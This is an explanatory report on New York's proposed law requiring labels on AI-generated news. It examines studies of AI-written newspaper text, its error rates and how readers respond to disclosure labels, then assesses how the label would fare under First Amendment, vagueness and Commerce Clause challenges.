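The unions have continued to make their case directly to employers. In November Schleuss urged publishers to focus on "humans that are telling stories" instead of AI (Tameez, 2026, *How the U.S.'s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught*). If Hochul signs the bill, a union whose contract bans replacing workers with AI could use a labelled story as evidence that software was doing its members' work. But a manager could avoid the label by rewriting the draft enough to qualify for the copyright exemption.

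## How much news is made with AI and what labels do to readers

The unions hope a label will make publishers less willing to replace people with AI, which depends on readers noticing the label and caring about it. The bill's findings are also based on the assumptions that AI-made news is spreading and that it can be false or plagiarized. Researchers have tested most of these assumptions, although their labels differed from the one New York would require.

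### AI-written text in American newspapers

Newsrooms use AI much more often than they publish text it has written. In a 2023 survey cited by the R Street Institute, roughly 70% of journalists said their organizations used generative AI for tasks such as transcribing interviews, drafting headlines and translating. The best estimate for published text is about 9% of newspaper articles, from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025).

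They collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers between 15 June and 15 September 2025 and ran each one through the detector Pangram. It classed 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked machine-written and others looked human. The combined share varied widely:

| Articles | Flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
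| Newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| News in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* | 0.7% |
| Opinion pieces in the same three papers | 4.6% |

A minority of smaller papers use AI heavily, which pushes up the average for the group. The mean share of flagged articles at smaller papers was 8.5%, but at half of them it was 2.9% or less. Rates also varied by owner and subject. Pangram flagged 81% of weather stories at Advance Publications, which discloses its use of AI for weather reports, and under 1% of all articles at Hearst's newspapers. War and crime coverage had some of the lowest rates.

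Most of the flagged articles in other languages were in Spanish. Russell and colleagues suggest that bilingual outlets rely more on translation and other automation, but their test makes translation alone a less likely explanation. They had an AI model translate 300 English articles, a third of them classed as human-written, and checked the translations with Pangram. After translation into Spanish, the classification changed from human to AI in only four cases, and from AI to human in 32. Some Spanish-language outlets may therefore be publishing stories that AI wrote, rather than translations of reporters' work. In New York, a translation of a reporter's story might qualify for the copyright exemption, but an unedited AI-written story wouldn't.

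The label would probably miss most of the flagged opinion pieces. About 86% of them were mixed, and many came from guest contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists. A senator who writes half of an article herself has probably contributed enough for copyright.

### How far to trust the 9% figure

False alarms can't explain a result this large. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly anyone was using AI to write for newspapers. At that rate, about 0.1%, the main sample would produce about 190 false alarms, but Pangram flagged 17,059 articles.

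Disagreement between detectors is a bigger problem. The researchers took 500 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and ran them through a rival detector, GPTZero, which classed 108 as human-written. If GPTZero was right about all 108, the share of AI-generated articles would fall from 5.2% to about 4.1%. That would still be thousands of articles, but neither detector can prove whether AI wrote a given article.

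A "mixed" verdict also doesn't show whether a chatbot polished three paragraphs or drafted the whole story, and New York's label requirement depends on that difference.

The sample has gaps too. The researchers could use only 1,528 of the 6,175 newspaper websites on their initial list, because the rest were unreachable or lacked working news feeds. They left out print-only papers, broadcasters and podcasts, all of which the New York bill covers. Some of the researchers work for Pangram and have an interest in its reputation, although Jabarian and Imas, the economists who tested commercial detectors, also found it accurate.

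The figure is now more than a year old. In June, the team announced on its website (AI News Audit, *Updates*, 2026) that it had added newer articles and rescored the old ones with a later version of Pangram, but it gave no new overall percentage. In a December paper, *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether different detectors agree. The latest Pangram classed 812 of 1,000 recent news articles as human-written and flagged the other 188. The paper didn't measure how common AI writing is, so this result doesn't show that the share has doubled.

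Estimates for the web as a whole are much higher. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The search marketing firm Graphite estimates that around half of new English-language articles are written mainly by AI, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Graphite's figure is higher partly because it counts only newly published pages, while the 24% estimate also includes pages that have been online for years. Both samples include business websites and product lists, so neither figure measures journalism.

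### Few newspapers tell their readers

The evidence on disclosure supports the bill more clearly. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. They also looked for a public AI policy on each newspaper's website and found none at 186. Of the other 14 newspapers, 12 allowed some AI use and two banned it.

The sample included mixed articles, so some of the 193 without a disclosure wouldn't have needed New York's label. A few may have been human-written articles that Pangram flagged by mistake. But these exceptions are unlikely to account for most of the 193.

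The researchers also followed ten reporters whose recent work Pangram had flagged several times. Pangram flagged almost nothing they wrote before November 2022 and about 40% of their articles from 2025. None of the ten told readers about using AI. The researchers chose them for their repeated flags, so they aren't typical, but their case shows that a familiar byline doesn't guarantee human writing.

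### Errors in published stories

The evidence most relevant to the bill's concern about false content comes from the same newspaper study, which checked 200 articles for hallucinations. These are plausible statements that are false or have no support in the sources. The researchers found at least one in 41 of 100 articles classed as AI-generated and in five of 100 classed as human-written. With samples this small, the true rates could be roughly 32% to 51% for the AI articles and 2% to 11% for the human ones, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

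Some of the mistakes were easy to check. An article about a newspaper's own history said the paper printed five days a week, when it printed twice a week. In an article about a public meeting, the quotations mostly didn't match the transcript.

AI may not be responsible for the whole gap. The flagged articles came disproportionately from certain small papers and chains, which may have fewer editors and make more mistakes anyway. The study also didn't measure errors in mixed articles. The 41% rate covers only text that looked machine-written throughout, and it reflects the AI systems of mid-2025. It shouldn't be applied to every newsroom that uses AI.

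In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published a study of about 3,000 answers that the chatbots ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries judged the answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

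Those results are worrying for people who get their news from chatbots, but they are weak evidence about newsrooms. No editor reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, and the AI company is responsible for the mistakes even when the answer names a newspaper as its source. The bill regulates news media, so it probably wouldn't require a label on ChatGPT's answers. Its findings refer to false content from AI without distinguishing chatbot errors from newsroom errors. The chatbot results are relevant to news companies only when they offer their own automated products, as Politico did with its report builder.

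### Copying other outlets' work

There is less evidence on plagiarism. Russell and colleagues compared the articles in their collection with one another and found many that shared most of their content. Pangram classed 3.1% of the near-exact copies as AI-generated, which is below the rate for the whole collection, and 14.3% of the articles that were very similar but not identical.

One would expect that pattern if some outlets were using chatbots to reword existing stories. It doesn't prove plagiarism, because a newspaper chain can legitimately produce several versions of its own article, and papers that subscribe to a news agency may adapt its copy. Fahy's complaint about outlets that rework *Times Union* stories without credit fits the evidence, but nobody seems to have measured how common this practice is.

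AI text can also reach readers through quotations. Among articles classed as human-written whose quotations the researchers could analyze, 3.4% contained at least one quotation that looked AI-generated. For example, a mayor's office might use a chatbot to write a statement that a reporter then quotes accurately. The article wouldn't need a label, because the reporter wrote most of it.

### Labels lower trust in true stories too

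In most experiments, people trust news less when it is labeled as made by AI. In two experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi asked 4,976 people in the United States and Britain how accurate they found a set of headlines and whether they would share them. Some of the headlines were labeled "AI-generated." The label lowered both ratings, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline false.

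The law is meant to protect readers from false content, but a label that lowers belief in true and false headlines alike would make readers more cautious without making them better at telling the two apart.

In "Or They Could Just Not Use It?" (2025), Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon tested whole articles written by AI on 1,483 Americans. Participants who saw an AI label rated the news organization about half a point lower on an 11-point trust scale, but they didn't rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. The drop was concentrated among people who already trusted the news and knew more about journalism, so an outlet that labels its AI articles could lose trust among its most loyal readers.

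Requiring everyone to disclose may not remove this penalty. In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of credits for AI content on social media. The experiments weren't mainly about news.

If 41% of fully AI-written articles contain a false statement, it is sensible for readers to trust them a little less. This is unfair only to a publisher that has checked every fact.

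Labels also don't necessarily make people resist an argument. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who had written it. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how far opinions moved. A label on an AI-written opinion article might therefore inform readers without making the article less persuasive.

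### Whether wording and detail matter

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment suggests that an undefined "AI-generated" label lowers trust because readers assume no person was involved. When the researchers didn't define the term, participants reacted much as they did when told that AI had done everything. When the researchers explained that AI had only helped to improve the text, the loss of trust largely disappeared.

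More explanation doesn't always help, though. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 40 people read short articles about politics and lifestyle that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written. Some articles had no disclosure, some had a single line, and others had a paragraph with a description of what the AI had done, a statement that a person had reviewed the text, and an address for reporting errors. Participants rated their trust in the article and the fictional outlet, could spend a token to see the original source, and decided whether they would subscribe.

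Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust scores and subscriptions. With a one-line disclosure, both were about the same as with none, although it led people to check sources more often. For the largely AI-written articles, it described the text as "largely generated with the help of an AI tool", which is close to New York's notice.

This is weak evidence in the bill's favor. With only 40 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a drop as small as the one Toff and Simon found. The researchers also told people to read the disclosure first, and ordinary readers may skip it.

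The detailed label failed even though it included a promise of human review, so adding "an editor checked this story" to a label may not win back much trust. Listing sources may work better. In Toff and Simon's experiment, showing the sources behind an AI-written article eliminated most of the loss of trust, possibly because readers can check sources but have to take the publisher's word about review.

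New York's label covers only the origin of content, and labels of that kind have different effects from warnings about harm. In research summarized by *Unspectacular Feed*, both kinds reduced belief in misleading social media posts, but a label that only identified AI content had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the post. Warnings about harm were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

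### What readers may conclude from a missing label

Labeling some stories may make the others look more reliable than they are. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated this in an experiment with 5,271 people. Participants who saw warnings on some false headlines rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The researchers called this the implied truth effect. It disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, presumably because a missing warning no longer suggested that someone had checked the story.

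An AI label is about authorship rather than truth, so the effect might be weaker or take another form, in which readers assume that a person wrote everything unlabeled. The copyright exemption in New York's bill would often make that assumption wrong.

### What people say they want

Surveys show strong support for disclosure. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 76% of Americans thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether text, pictures and videos were AI-generated, but only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could. The question wasn't specifically about news.

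In a 2024 survey by Trusting News, a project that helps journalists earn public trust, about 94% of more than 6,000 respondents wanted newsrooms to disclose their use of AI. Participating newsrooms recruited people from their own audiences, so the result doesn't represent the general public. In the project's 2025 report, more than 60% said news organizations should use AI only if they set clear ethical guidelines and policies, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. The bill as introduced, which had rules on review and sources, came closer to that than the passed version does.

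In 2025 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, asked people in six countries how comfortable they were with news made in different ways. Twelve percent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI under human oversight, 43% with news made mostly by people with some help from AI, and 62% with news made entirely by people. Comfort rose with human involvement, but it was still 19 points lower for news made mostly by people with AI help than for news made without AI.

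People also don't always act as their answers suggest. In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, about two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed disclosure, the only one that reduced trust in the news.

### The sponsors' 76% figure

Fahy and Rozic have used a different 76% figure. At a rally in May, Fahy cited the "National Broadcasters Association" for the claim that more than 76% of Americans were concerned about AI "stealing or reproducing journalism and local news stories", according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGAE, SAG-AFTRA, DGA & NewsGuild Rally Albany* (2026). The New York State Assembly repeated the claim when it announced that the bill had passed.

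The figure was 76%, not more, and comes from the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's national lobbying group. NAB's *New Survey Reveals Public Concern Over AI's Impact on Journalism* (2025) also reported 77% support for a federal law against AI taking journalism without permission or payment. The polling firm OnMessage conducted the survey, and Radio Ink's *Poll* describes the respondents as voters. NAB's release doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions.

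The sponsors described the poll's subject correctly, but the poll doesn't show that people want labels. Someone can object to AI companies copying a newspaper's work without caring whether the newspaper used AI to write a weather report. "Stealing" is also a loaded word, and most people are likely to be concerned about theft.

The passed bill does little about that concern. It doesn't stop AI companies from copying articles or make them pay, as broadcasters wanted Congress to do. If another outlet simply ran a story through a chatbot, the bill would require a label but still let the outlet publish it. The New York State Broadcasters Association opposes the bill, although its national counterpart's poll has been used to promote it. Pew's 76% figure would have been better support for a disclosure law.

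### Where New York's label would catch errors

The table estimates how well the label would identify unreliable stories. It applies the newspaper study's rates to 1,000 typical articles, assuming that publishers label every article Pangram would class as AI-generated and no others.

| Pangram's verdict | Articles | Articles with a false or unsupported statement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 52 | About 21 | Yes |
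| Mixed | 39 | Not measured | No |
| Human-written | 909 | About 45 | No |

A labeled article would be about eight times as likely to contain an error as an unlabeled human-written one, so the label would give readers useful information. But the researchers' check would have found no error in 31 of the 52 labeled articles, and at least two-thirds of the articles with errors would have no label. If the error rate for human-written articles is 2%, the low end of its likely range, unlabeled articles would still contain about as many errors in total as labeled ones.

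A lower threshold would add the 39 mixed articles, but nobody knows whether they have an unusual number of mistakes. It could also include stories that AI had barely changed. Desai and colleagues note that text in one set of test documents is classed as AI-written after an edit that typically changes only 2% of the words, while Pangram requires a larger change. Readers who take any AI label to mean full automation would greatly overestimate AI's role in such a story. A fairly high threshold therefore suits a label as blunt as New York's.

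The threshold for requiring a label could still be better targeted. "Substantially created by generative artificial intelligence" describes an AI article that no editor has read fairly well, but readers are likely to misunderstand the label when an editor has checked the article line by line. A publisher can reduce the misunderstanding by keeping the required notice short and linking it to the story's sources and an account of who checked them. In the study by Prajod and colleagues, most participants who preferred a one-line notice also wanted the option to open a fuller explanation.

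## Whether the label would survive a court challenge

A newspaper or news website would probably win a First Amendment challenge to the label. New York would be ordering publishers to print a statement it had chosen, and courts rarely allow this outside advertising and other commercial speech. The state's best defense is that the statement is short and factual, which may persuade some judges.

If Hochul signs the bill, publishers could sue Attorney General Letitia James in the 60 days before it takes effect, without waiting to be fined. They could ask for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case continued. To get one, they would mainly have to show that they were likely to win. James, who would defend the law, advocated for its passage, according to *NYNPA’s Legislative Session Wrap-up* (2026) by Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association.

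### Who has objected, and how supporters answer

Industry groups warned the Assembly speaker in a June letter that the bill conflicts with decades of precedent against state regulation of the press, according to the R Street Institute. Book publishers, technology industry groups and civil society organizations also opposed it. The New York State Broadcasters Association describes the opposing coalition as including "nearly every news entity in New York", though it represents owners, and unions at many of the same companies support the bill.

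The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, objected on 16 June that the bill invites courts and the attorney general to police how news organizations use new technology. It also warned that outlets might soften their coverage of the officials who enforce the law, the Ethics and Journalism Initiative reported. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press planned to send Hochul its own letter.

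Supporters have made a much less developed legal case in public. According to Kennedy, Fahy told Borrello in the Senate debate that the label isn't unconstitutional compelled speech because other potentially harmful consumer products carry labels too. Kennedy opposes the act, but the argument she reports is serious and resembles the defense the state's lawyers would probably develop.

### Why strict scrutiny probably applies

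The First Amendment protects a right not to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire couldn't punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his license plate. The right extends to statements of fact. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charity.

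Under *Riley*, the label would also count as a content-based rule, because making speakers add a statement changes the content of what they say. Such a rule must pass strict scrutiny unless an exception applies, and Calvert expects that the label would have to.

| Test | What the state must show | Usual use |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The notice is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate interest, and not unduly burdensome | Disclosures in commercial speech |
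| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule directly serves a substantial interest and burdens little more speech than necessary | Other limits on commercial speech |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means | Content-based rules on news, politics and art |

New York could reply that the requirement depends on the use of AI, not on an article's subject or opinion. An AI-written article praising Hochul and one attacking her would need the same label. This is a good answer to a charge of political bias, but the state would still be choosing what the label says.

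Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee thinks the label favors a viewpoint. He told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that making publishers disclose their use of one technology and not others "forces them to take a position on this public controversy". His argument seems overstated for an article that a chatbot wrote and no editor read before publication, since the required words express no opinion about AI. It is more convincing when an editor has checked every fact and believes the label will make readers doubt an accurate story.

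The state might also argue that machine-written text is not anyone's speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A publisher has a simpler argument than a chatbot company because it chose to publish the text, and the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects the selection of other people's material. That argument is weaker for a site that posts thousands of articles with no human selection.

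### Three cases that favor publishers

In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously held unconstitutional a Florida law that entitled candidates to free space in a newspaper to answer its attacks on them, in as prominent a position as the original. The *Herald* had run editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader who was running for the state legislature, and refused to print his reply.

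The court gave two reasons. The law penalized criticism, because printing replies cost money and took up space, so editors might avoid controversy. It also intruded on editors' decisions about what to publish, which the court thought was a violation even if compliance cost nothing. The first reason barely applies to a one-line label. The second applies fairly directly, although a disclosure about the paper's own article interferes less than an opponent's essay would. Two justices added that the ruling didn't address laws requiring newspapers to retract statements proved false and defamatory, but New York's label requirement doesn't depend on proof of falsehood.

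*Tornillo* protects newspapers most clearly. In *Red Lion* (1969), the Supreme Court let the federal government require broadcasters to give airtime to people attacked on the air, but that decision relied on federal licensing of scarce frequencies. New York doesn't license stations, so it would have trouble using *Red Lion* to defend a label on radio or television.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned centers that counsel pregnant women against abortion. California required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centers had to disclose that they had no medical license, both on their premises and in their advertisements. The Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that both requirements were likely unconstitutional.

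The first notice promoted services that the centers opposed, and California could have advertised those services itself. The second was a plain statement of fact, but the court found that California had shown only a hypothetical need for it and that the requirement was too burdensome. For example, a two-word billboard might have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

New York's position is better than California's in some ways. The label is short and describes the publisher's own article, and the state can't provide the same information through an advertising campaign because it doesn't know which articles AI wrote. The majority also said it wasn't questioning factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. But the decision makes it hard to argue that a notice is constitutional just because it is factual.

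*Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) is the closest of the three because it involved a disclosure law for online news sites. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required large websites to publish who had bought each political advertisement and how much they had paid, and to keep records for state inspectors. *The Washington Post*, *The Baltimore Sun* and other publishers sued. The federal appeals court for the region upheld an order that stopped Maryland from enforcing the law against them. It left open whether strict scrutiny applied, because it thought the law would fail an easier test too.

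One problem was that Maryland's law didn't fit its aim well. The Russian campaign had relied mainly on unpaid social media posts, while the law put new duties on news sites for paid advertisements. The judges also objected to state inspection of publishers' records. New York's subpoena power would raise the same objection, and its bill covers the news itself, which has stronger protection than a record of who bought an advertisement. *McManus* isn't binding in New York, and Maryland's law required more information than New York's single-sentence label, but a New York judge would have to take the ruling seriously.

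### Whether the label is like a product disclosure

*Zauderer* (1985) is the main precedent for Fahy's comparison with product labels. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for that omission because a seller has little constitutional interest in withholding factual information about the terms of a service.

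The federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, has applied *Zauderer* broadly. It upheld Vermont's labels on light bulbs containing mercury and New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts, although neither rule was mainly meant to correct deceptive advertising. If a court treated news articles like these products, the label would have a good chance of surviving.

But a newspaper article isn't commercial speech just because the newspaper makes money. Commercial speech mostly means advertising and other speech that proposes a sale. Rottman told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the category is "relatively narrow", and courts have long excluded news from it. If a newspaper ran an advertisement claiming that "our reporters write every story", New York could require that claim to be truthful because the advertisement is commercial speech. The article printed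 beneath it would still have full First Amendment protection.

Purnell raises a different objection, that a "vague message about AI assisting in content creation" could hardly count as purely factual. This is more persuasive as a criticism of the bill's threshold for requiring a notice than of the notice itself. "Substantially created by generative artificial intelligence" is a factual statement, though people will disagree about when it is true.

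*The Right Not to Speak* (Calvert, 2026) argues that laws in California and elsewhere requiring social media platforms to carry warnings are probably unconstitutional because the warnings express the government's subjective views about the platforms' dangers. New York's label would be easier to defend because it doesn't warn readers that AI news is dangerous or wrong. But FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argues that mandatory AI disclosures can taint honest speech, and the experiments in which labels lowered belief in true headlines support that concern.

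The Second Circuit's decision in *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996) may be as important as the Supreme Court cases. Vermont had required a label on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The state relied on consumers' wish to know how farmers had produced the milk and didn't claim that it was unsafe. The court said that "consumer curiosity alone" couldn't justify making dairies state even an accurate fact.

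Fahy's argument that the public has a right to know whether people or machines produced the news is much like Vermont's. New York would do better to rely on accuracy, where it could cite the much higher error rate that Russell and colleagues found in AI-generated newspaper articles. Vermont had no comparable evidence about its milk. But this evidence wouldn't make news commercial speech.

The state could also try to satisfy strict scrutiny, which is difficult but possible. In *Evergreen Association v. City of New York* (2014), the Second Circuit upheld a rule that pregnancy centers disclose whether they had a licensed medical provider on staff, but rejected two broader notices. It thought the short disclosure was the least restrictive way to prevent harmful confusion. *Riley* also left room for a rule requiring fundraisers to disclose that they are professionals. These examples suggest that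 a brief statement of who is speaking has a better chance than a long state message. However, delayed medical care is a more obvious danger than an unlabeled sports report.

### The 1913 ruling on newspapers

*Lewis Publishing v. Morgan* (1913) is the best precedent New York has for requiring a label in a newspaper. Congress had required newspapers and magazines that used cheap second-class mail to disclose their owners and mark paid articles as advertisements. Two New York newspaper companies challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A similar marking rule remains in federal law.

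The two rules closely resemble each other because both require a short, true notice about where an item came from in order to correct a false assumption. A reader in 1913 might have thought an editor had chosen an article on its merits when a railroad had paid for it, and a reader today might think a reporter wrote an article when a chatbot did.

But the Supreme Court treated the 1913 rule as a condition for using a subsidized mail service, not as a general power to regulate the press. New York's bill applies to outlets that receive nothing from the state. The two notices also concern different kinds of deception. A hidden payment conceals that someone else is speaking through the newspaper to promote something, while a publisher that runs an AI-written council report is still the speaker.

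*Lewis* also predates most of the Supreme Court's modern First Amendment law, which the Court began developing after the First World War, and it came six decades before *Tornillo*. A judge could distinguish *Lewis* without overruling it.

New York could get closer to *Lewis* by making labels a condition of a state benefit. The state already gives local news outlets payroll tax credits worth $30 million a year, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, and could require recipients to label AI-written stories. This approach would also carry some legal risk, because the Supreme Court limits the conditions governments may place on such benefits, especially conditions that control speech outside the funded program. It also would not cover the anonymous websites that worry Fahy most.

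### What the state says it is trying to achieve

Under strict scrutiny, the state would need to identify a real problem and show that the label helps solve it. The findings in the bill the state Senate passed describe false content and plagiarism, and declare a strong interest in "the preservation of human news work".

The jobs finding probably harms the state's case. It suggests that lawmakers meant the label to discourage AI-written news by making it less attractive to readers and publishers. Publishers would quote the finding in any lawsuit, and they could also point out that the bill requires only news media to use the label. A company can issue an AI-written press release without a label, but a newspaper that publishes the release as news might have to add one. The Supreme Court has been suspicious of laws that single out the press since at least *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which it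 struck down a special tax on paper and ink.

The finding can also be read more favorably. In the *Turner Broadcasting* cases of the 1990s, the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring cable companies to carry local stations, accepting that the government has an important interest in preserving local television as a source of information. New York could similarly argue that a chatbot can summarize a council meeting only if somebody has attended it, so preserving reporters preserves the information that everyone else uses.

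That argument might establish a serious public interest, but it wouldn't show that the label serves that interest. The court in *Turner* used intermediate scrutiny because the cable rules didn't depend on the content of programs. Those rules also directly kept stations on the air, while New York's label doesn't protect any reporter's job. The tax credit supports newsroom jobs more directly, without requiring anyone to say anything.

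Preventing deception is a better justification, but the bill fits that purpose loosely. It requires a label on an accurate AI-written weather forecast or an AI-written horoscope, but not on a false story written by a person. The copyright exemption makes the mismatch worse because it rewards rewriting rather than fact-checking.

The same exemption would help the state on another point, because it limits the label mostly to items with very little human writing and so forces fewer publishers to speak against their will. A court would therefore have to weigh a rule that burdens relatively little speech but has an odd standard for which speech it covers.

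New York could have drafted a narrower law that required a label only for AI-written news that nobody had checked, or that excluded horoscopes and entertainment. Either change would match the concern about errors much better. The attorney general might also use existing laws against deceptive business practices when a site invents reporters to attract subscribers. If a judge thought these options would work about as well, the current label would fail strict scrutiny.

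### Recent rulings on other disclosure laws

Courts have recently been more favorable to disclosure laws for businesses than to laws about AI in political speech. A federal court in Manhattan dismissed a First Amendment challenge to New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which requires stores to tell customers when an algorithm set a price using their personal data. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* treats this and another ruling as signs of an emerging consensus that courts will judge AI disclosure laws as regulations of commercial speech.

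That conclusion fits a price tag but is harder to apply to a newspaper. A store's notice describes an offer to sell something, and the consensus, if there is one, comes from cases about companies' products and prices.

Another New York decision may be more useful to the state. A federal judge threw out X Corp.'s challenge to a law requiring social media companies to disclose details of their content-moderation policies, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*. Moderation involves choices about what users can see, so it resembles editing more than pricing does. But a statement of company policy differs from a notice at the top of each article. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states had blocked parts of a similar California law, so judges disagree even about policy disclosures.

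The same appeals court is now considering California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. On 4 March 2026, trial judge Jesus Bernal refused a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to suspend the law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that he still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its First Amendment claim, and that he examined the law more closely than courts traditionally examine regulatory disclosures.

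California wants the appeals court to apply rational basis review, a very lenient test, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The state also argues that public transparency is "an important governmental interest", Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. A victory for California would strengthen the general case for AI transparency laws, but it would help New York less than it might seem, because a newspaper isn't in the same position as a developer describing its product.

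Laws about political deepfakes are a closer comparison, and they have done badly in court. A Montana political committee used synthetic media in flyers to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to candidates' photographs. On 16 September 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against the state's deepfake law that protects only the committee and its treasurer, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The judge accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found the law too broad to survive strict scrutiny.

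In 2024, a federal judge in California blocked most of another deepfake law after a satirist challenged it. The required label would have covered the entire frame of his video. New York's notice could be much smaller, and neither deepfake law was mainly about news articles. But both cases involved AI-made material that people published to inform or persuade the public, and the judges didn't give the states more leeway because of the technology.

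### Vagueness

Even a permissible disclosure rule has to be clear. Under the Due Process Clause, a law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it requires or if it gives officials too much freedom to decide whom to punish. Courts apply this rule more strictly to laws that affect speech. Calvert argues that the undefined word "substantially" creates both problems.

Vagueness alone probably wouldn't defeat the whole bill. Many valid laws use the word "substantial", and courts usually don't let someone whose conduct is clearly covered by a law challenge it as vague for others. A publisher that posts chatbot articles without reading them can't plausibly claim to be unsure whether AI substantially created them. A newspaper that uses AI to translate its reporters' stories would have a much stronger vagueness claim.

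The copyright exemption adds to the uncertainty, because the translating newspaper can't be sure its translations are eligible. New York's judges could reduce the problem by adopting Fahy's definition, under which "substantially" usually means "mostly". The bill doesn't expressly authorize the attorney general to settle the question by regulation.

FIRE's concern about coverage of law enforcers also applies here, because New York's attorney general is an elected politician whom the same newspapers cover. Suppose two papers run AI translations, and the attorney general's office investigates only the one that has just criticized it. That paper could allege retaliation, but a vague standard would make it easier for the office to offer an innocent explanation.

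### Court orders about future stories

The usual objection to an injunction against a newspaper is that it may be a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an order that barred the publishers of a scandal sheet from producing another "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper. Courts have since treated prior restraints as almost always unconstitutional.

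An order to label future AI stories is much milder. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed an order that stopped a newspaper from sorting most job advertisements into "male" and "female" columns. The majority stressed that the order was clear and didn't suppress protected speech. New York could cite that case, but it concerned advertisements for illegal discrimination rather than news.

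An injunction to label one identified article would leave little doubt about what the outlet had to do. Section 1803 allows a broader order against "any further violation", which would leave the outlet unsure how "substantially" applied to every later story. The outlet would usually have to obey an injunction until a court lifted it, even if it thought the injunction unconstitutional.

Rottman's warning that courts could halt publication is therefore most realistic when an outlet refuses to use the label or can't tell whether it applies. Under the bill's severability clause, a court could strike down only the injunction power and leave the fines in place, but striking down the labeling duty would leave nothing useful.

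### Publishers outside New York

The bill covers content that is merely "accessible" in New York, so an Ohio publisher could object that one state is setting rules for the whole internet. The Constitution's Commerce Clause limits state laws that burden trade between states. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge used it to block a New York law on online material harmful to minors.

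The argument that the label unconstitutionally burdens out-of-state publishers is weaker since *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were outside California. The Court said that effects in other states don't automatically make a law invalid. New York's label requirement treats local and outside publishers alike, and adding one line to a webpage costs less than rebuilding a barn to meet California's rules.

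The burden would grow if other states adopted different rules. One state might require the label "AI-generated" and another a longer notice, both at the top of the page. Publishers could show each state's readers a different version, but small sites might find that difficult. The R Street Institute predicts such a patchwork, though no other state has a law on how newsrooms may use AI.

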